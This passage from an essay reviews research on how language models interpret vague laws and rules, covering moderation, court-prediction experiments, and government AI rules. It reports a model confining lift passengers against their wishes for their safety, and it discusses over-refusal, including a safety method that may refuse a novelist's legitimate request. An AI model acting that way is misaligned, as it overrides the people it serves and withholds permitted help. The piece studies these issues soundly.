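If the Texas A&M official had asked exactly the same question twice and got the same answer, she would have learned only that the tool was consistent, because a model can repeat one disputable reading indefinitely. When a rule doesn't settle a case, a model can fill the gap from its training, follow the prompt's suggestion, or report that the case is undecided. A careful lawyer would report the doubt first, but researchers have hardly tested whether models do so.

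### Where the wording runs out

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model filling gaps in its rules. GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. The prompt mentioned a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this insisted on going to the lobby, the model kept them locked in the lift for their safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked more harm than good. Asimov's laws don't say whether confinement counts as harm or how to weigh it against infection, so the model had to rely on something other than the laws to decide.

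He and colleagues also tested whether models read rules narrowly or broadly when given no guidance. They took 56 rules from the published principles of Anthropic's model Claude and asked five open models whether AI answers in real conversations complied with them. Each model judged the answers under a narrow reading, under a broad reading and without guidance. When the two readings gave opposite results, all five models' unguided judgements matched the broad reading more often. The tendency varied by rule, and most models favoured the narrow reading of a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. Nobody has run this test on criminal offences, but a broad default would fit the many false alarms that von Cossel and Gnadt and colleagues got from prompts that merely named the offence.

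Models also follow the prompt, which is useful when it contains the law but lets people steer a model toward the answer they want. *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026) tested two models with different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. Definitions from laws and platform policies generally steered the models better than definitions built with an academic framework, though the effect depended on the model. Political personas also steer models, and the judge in the humanities grants case suspected that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons it inferred its user wanted.

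Most tests, including von Cossel's and the GermEval competition, give systems no way to report doubt. On the defamation tweets, Gemma 4 26B sometimes responded with requests for more information, but it almost never did so when its prompt included examples with definite answers.

### How stable the readings are

Rewording a question can change a model's interpretation. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether legal terms covered particular situations, and found that changing the question's format could lead to a very different conclusion. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. The law professor Jonathan Choi, who had earlier thought models showed considerable promise as a source of objective answers, reported in 2025 that their judgements depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased and which model was used. The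 Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), a blog post about an article by James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein, calls the experimental results in this field "brittle and arbitrary".

However, Pruss and Allen (2025) report in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that models' answers about which objects are vehicles, the question in Hart's example of a park rule, correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. But a list that includes clear cases such as buses can produce a good correlation even if the model and the public disagree about contested ones such as bicycles. Agreement may be worse where values are at stake. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, found a "pronounced mismatch" between GPT's decisions and people's in the trolley problem and similar dilemmas.

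Different models also apply the same rule differently. For 20 of the 56 rules that He and colleagues tested, at least one of the five models differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one of which requires an answer to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

These figures count a conversation as a disagreement if even one of the five models dissents, so they are higher than the rate at which any two models disagree. If each model departs from the usual answer independently and equally often, disagreement in half of the conversations means that two randomly chosen models agree about 77 per cent of the time. If there is disagreement in 85 per cent of conversations, they agree about 56 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. However, the rules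 tested are far vaguer than § 130, and the models were mid-sized open ones from 2024 and 2025.

### Thirteen human rights cases

*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) reports a Max Planck Institute experiment that tested newer models on a real court's decisions, to see whether legal doctrine, the concepts and tests that courts have developed, keeps a model close to the court's own interpretation. The experiment used the right to freedom of assembly in Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires judges to weigh a protest against interests such as the flow of traffic.

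Seven models received the court registry's short summary of the facts in 13 cases. They had to predict, with reasons, whether the court would find a violation. In the simplest version, they got nothing else. A second version added an outline of the legal test. In the other four, software retrieved material for each case from the court's guide to its own case law, as relevant passages, a map of linked legal concepts and precedents, or both. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 merged the passages and the map into a plan listing the questions and precedents that mattered. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the court's decision.

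| Material added to the facts | All seven models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 77% | 64% | 85% | 38% |
| Outline of the legal test | 75% | 77% | 77% | 92% | 39% |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 46% |
| Map of concepts and precedents | 87% | 92% | 87% | 85% | 69% |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 69% |
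| Passages and map, merged into a plan | 96% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 85% |

Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect. The retrieved passages helped on average, but the outline of the test alone made no significant difference. A statute or a bare list of its elements may therefore be much less useful to a model than an account of how courts have applied it. However, GPT-5 did worse with the retrieved passages, making 7 correct predictions out of 13 instead of 11.

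With only thirteen cases, each one changes the score by almost 8 percentage points. The court finds a violation in the large majority of its judgments, so a program that always predicted one might also score well. The newer models' training data may also include the judgments. The researchers answer that a model that simply recalled the result would gain nothing from doctrine, but the extra material could also help a model retrieve a judgment it had only partly memorised. The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are better evidence because their training ended before the court decided any of the cases. Even these results could be inflated if the 2025 guide cites some of the judgments.

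How well the models reasoned was a poor guide to whether their predictions were correct. Other language models graded the reasoning, mainly on legal criteria such as the use of precedents. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the higher overall quality score only about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When the models were given passages from the guide, higher-scoring answers were somewhat less likely to be correct. A reviewer who trusts a well-argued draft could therefore easily approve a wrong one.

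Concern about political steering motivated the experiment, but the experiment doesn't test for it. Engel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is easy to push models towards a chosen ideology, and they expect lawyers to write submissions designed to get a favourable answer. They hope that having to argue in legal categories restrains a model as it restrains a judge with political goals. But none of the six versions contained a slanted submission or a political instruction, so the results show only that doctrine moves predictions towards the court's decisions when such pressure is absent. To test resistance, researchers could add a partisan brief to each version and count how many predictions change. A model that responds strongly to added doctrine might respond just as strongly to the brief.

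The experiment also needed a right answer for each case, so it used cases that a court had since decided. It therefore can't show how a model should handle the slogan "from the river to the sea" while German courts contradict each other.

### Statutes as a standard for AI behaviour

Some researchers want AI systems to follow the law in their own behaviour. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that legal theory and AI alignment, the effort to make models conform to human values, face the same problem. Both use written language to shape decisions in situations nobody has yet seen.

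Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, tried this with French criminal law. They see law as clearer than a general principle such as doing what is best for humanity, and it already exists, so nobody has to write a new set of rules. Their method has four steps:

1. A model sorts the user's request into one or more of five themes: discrimination, confidential information, violence, fraud, or abuse of a vulnerable person.
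2. The model under test answers the request without guidance.
3. It receives articles of the French Penal Code that the researchers chose for the theme, and checks whether its answer could lead to a violation, "even minimally".
4. It rewrites the answer to remove anything harmful or unlawful.

They compared this with the revision stage of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its answers using written principles. The test used 1,000 requests designed to get round models' safeguards. GPT-5 judged which answers were harmful.

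| Model | Harmful at first | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Statutory AI also took less than half as long as the comparison method, because it needed one round of revision instead of four. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a second judge, ranked the methods the same way.

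It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the law. The statutory version also sorted requests by theme, and its final instruction banned anything that could encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, even in fiction. That instruction might have produced much of the improvement without the articles, and Delage and colleagues leave open whether the theme labels alone would be enough.

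The experiment doesn't test contested cases either. It used only requests that the classifier had linked to one of the offences, so a model that refused everything would have produced no harmful answers. Asking whether an answer could violate an article "even minimally" also calls for the broadest reading, whereas criminal courts must keep to readings that people could foresee. A novelist who asks for a convincing scene about a fraudster might get an explanation of the Penal Code instead.

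### Why critics want courts to decide

A statute is public and explicit, but its meaning depends on institutions and practices outside its text. He et al. list several in American law: courts follow earlier rulings, appeal courts correct inconsistent ones, judges can strike down a law that is too vague, and legislators leave records of what they intended. The written principles that companies give their models have almost none of these supports. Putting § 130 into a prompt gives a model the law's wording but not the courts that settle its meaning.

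Pruss and Allen reply to judges who would consult language models about what words mean. The American judge Kevin Newsom suggested this in a 2024 case about whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Supporters hope that a model trained on vast amounts of everyday language will be less subjective than a judge who picks a convenient dictionary definition.

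Pruss and Allen accept, for the sake of argument, that a model could match the public's understanding very closely. But they object that somebody has to make discretionary choices to get an answer, and that applying a legal term involves values as well as facts about language. Their main point, as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), is that the method replaces a judicial decision with the "aggregated subjective judgments" of other people. Ordinary speakers know what "vehicle" usually means, but they have no authority to decide who is fined under a rule that uses the word.

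Word frequencies can settle little about what a statute means, as a 2022 case shows. A Florida judge struck down the US government's mask requirement for public transport after considering the word "sanitation" in the statute. She distinguished two meanings, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought only the second would cover masks. She searched a collection of texts and found that the first was more common. But the more common meaning isn't necessarily the one the statute uses, and other scholars who repeated the analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

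Two other critics would object even to a model that predicted judges' decisions perfectly. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that the model's predictions would still rest on correlations in legal texts. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI has substantially shaped can keep the legitimacy of law made by people.

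These arguments are strongest against a model whose decisions are final. A platform has to act on a post long before any court does, and its human moderators also only predict how a judge would rule. A model's prediction doesn't take over the court's role if the user can afterwards get a decision from someone with authority to interpret the law, though in practice hardly any deleted post reaches a court.

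### Written as rules, enforced as standards

Keydar and colleagues argue that precise rules may not reduce how much a model has to interpret, because a language model can enforce a rule as if it were a standard. Facebook's hate speech policy has become long and rule-like, but a language model that enforces it responds to many contextual cues at once instead of just checking whether a post fits a category. Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions", meaning in effect a vast number of tiny rules, each fitted to a particular context, that nobody drafted or can read.

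They think this loses the advantages of both rules and standards. Users can't reliably predict decisions from the published rule, and power shifts from the people who write the policy to the system that enforces it. Users also don't get the reasoned weighing of interests that a judge applying a standard should provide, because the model works from statistical patterns. A company could train the model to apply its rules literally, but the model might then delete a reclaimed slur that a more flexible one would have left up.

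Outside reviewers tend to concentrate on the written policy, which makes the gap hard to see. In one of the first cases before Meta's Oversight Board, Facebook said it was irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the post, and wanted the Board to look only at the outcome.

Keydar and colleagues make a conceptual argument and ran no experiment to measure the gap. He and colleagues found that models applying identical rules gave different results, which supports the argument. The Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues counts partly against it, since detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged. Written rules evidently restrict what models do, but how much they do so varies between models and has to be measured for each.

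### Vague rules about what a model may say

Governments have also begun to write vague rules for AI systems themselves. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a phrase that could cover almost any political topic. The measures also ban content such as extremism and false information.

In 2024 a Chinese standards committee turned these duties into test quotas. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It needs at least 500 others that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The quotas set numerical limits on both excessive refusal and excessive openness, which most laws on platforms don't do. However, a model can meet both quotas on clear questions while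 its treatment of borderline ones remains unknown.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 responses were refusals. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person was born in China, and DeepSeek refused to describe Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

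A model can also omit information without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention an accusation or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models reported. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high omission rate for them. This evidence is weak because the models agreed on an accusation of crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were generally shorter.

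The study can't show that the Chinese rules caused these patterns. Censorship also affects the texts models are trained on, and a model may refuse because it has little information. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, though no comparable law applied. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

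The American rule applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered that these models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Under the order, DEI includes building concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into a model. Suppose a civil servant asks a model why Black Americans owned fewer homes than white Americans in 1960. An accurate answer would mention discriminatory lending, which many historians regard as an example of systemic racism. Developers might disagree about whether the duty of truthfulness requires the model to use that term or the duty of neutrality forbids it.

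The order lets a model express an ideological judgement if the user asks for one. The budget office's December 2025 guidance relies mainly on paperwork and sets no numerical pass mark for neutrality. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts and obtain documents such as the vendor's usage policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report bad outputs. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for shutting the system down, so a cautious vendor has a reason to make its model avoid ideological topics. Nobody appears to have measured whether models' answers have changed as a result.

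### Publishing the interpretation

An operator could write down how it reads a disputed term and give that text to both the model and the public. The best evidence that this makes judgements more consistent comes from He and colleagues. They told every model to use the same interpretive approach, such as a narrow reading, for the five rules that had divided the models most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the prompt specified no approach. The benefit varied, and for the rule about "humanity's benefit" only a few of the 12 approaches helped.

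They also had a program rewrite five rules until one model gave nearly the same answers under all 12 approaches. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the 12 judgements that give a particular answer. For yes-or-no answers, entropy is 0 if all 12 judgements agree, about 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly.

| Original rule: the response must ... | Entropy | Revised rule: the response must ... | Entropy |
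|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

The first revision turns a duty to oppose torture into a ban on promoting it, though most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change of meaning. A neutral summary of the history of slavery might break the original rule but would comply with the new one. As with the Bypass Strategy, the operator gets consistent answers partly by asking an easier question. The low entropy also comes from one model playing different roles, so it doesn't show that different models would agree.

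A published interpretation of a rule works only if the model applies it, and Ludwig and colleagues found that older models could give much the same answers whichever statute they were given. Publication at least lets outsiders check this by reversing one sentence of the interpretation and seeing whether the answers to the affected cases change.

### Abstaining and voting

Since models' own confidence scores have not reliably separated hard cases from easy ones, an operator could run several models and send a case to a person when they disagree. For the vaguest rules tested by He and colleagues, this would send more than 85 per cent of cases to a person. If the models err independently, referring only cases on which five models split three to two would reduce that share to roughly 47 per cent. For a rule on which the models disagree half the time, the same threshold would refer about 13 per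 cent, which a well-staffed operator might manage.

Unanimity among the five models doesn't prove that the law is clear, because if they all lean towards broad readings, they can agree on a case that would divide two courts. To find out how often this happens, an operator would need to refer a random sample of unanimous cases as well.

The same weakness limits majority voting. If five models are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But if all five share a misreading that affects one post in ten, the majority is wrong on those posts, however many models the operator adds. Voting can reduce random errors, and the winning GermEval system used nine models this way. But the Berlin courts and the Mannheim court take different approaches to a slogan, and nine models voting for the Berlin approach wouldn't make the Mannheim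 approach wrong.

### Appeal to a person

An appeal can take a case to somebody who, unlike a model, has the authority to decide it. But appeals worked in the Tilburg experiment because the appeals body was reliable and users knew they were right, and vague law weakens both conditions. The reviewer also needs enough time to examine the case and the power to change the result, which the acting head of the humanities agency lacked. Engel and colleagues expect overworked judges to be tempted to trust a model's draft.

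In a legal system, an appeal ruling also guides later cases. If a ruling only restores one post, the model can still remove similar ones. For the ruling to guide later decisions, the operator would have to add it to the published interpretation, with the court and date, and rerun the model on earlier posts that raised the same question. If two courts of equal rank disagree, the operator should record in the entry that the question is open and state what happens to such posts in the meantime.
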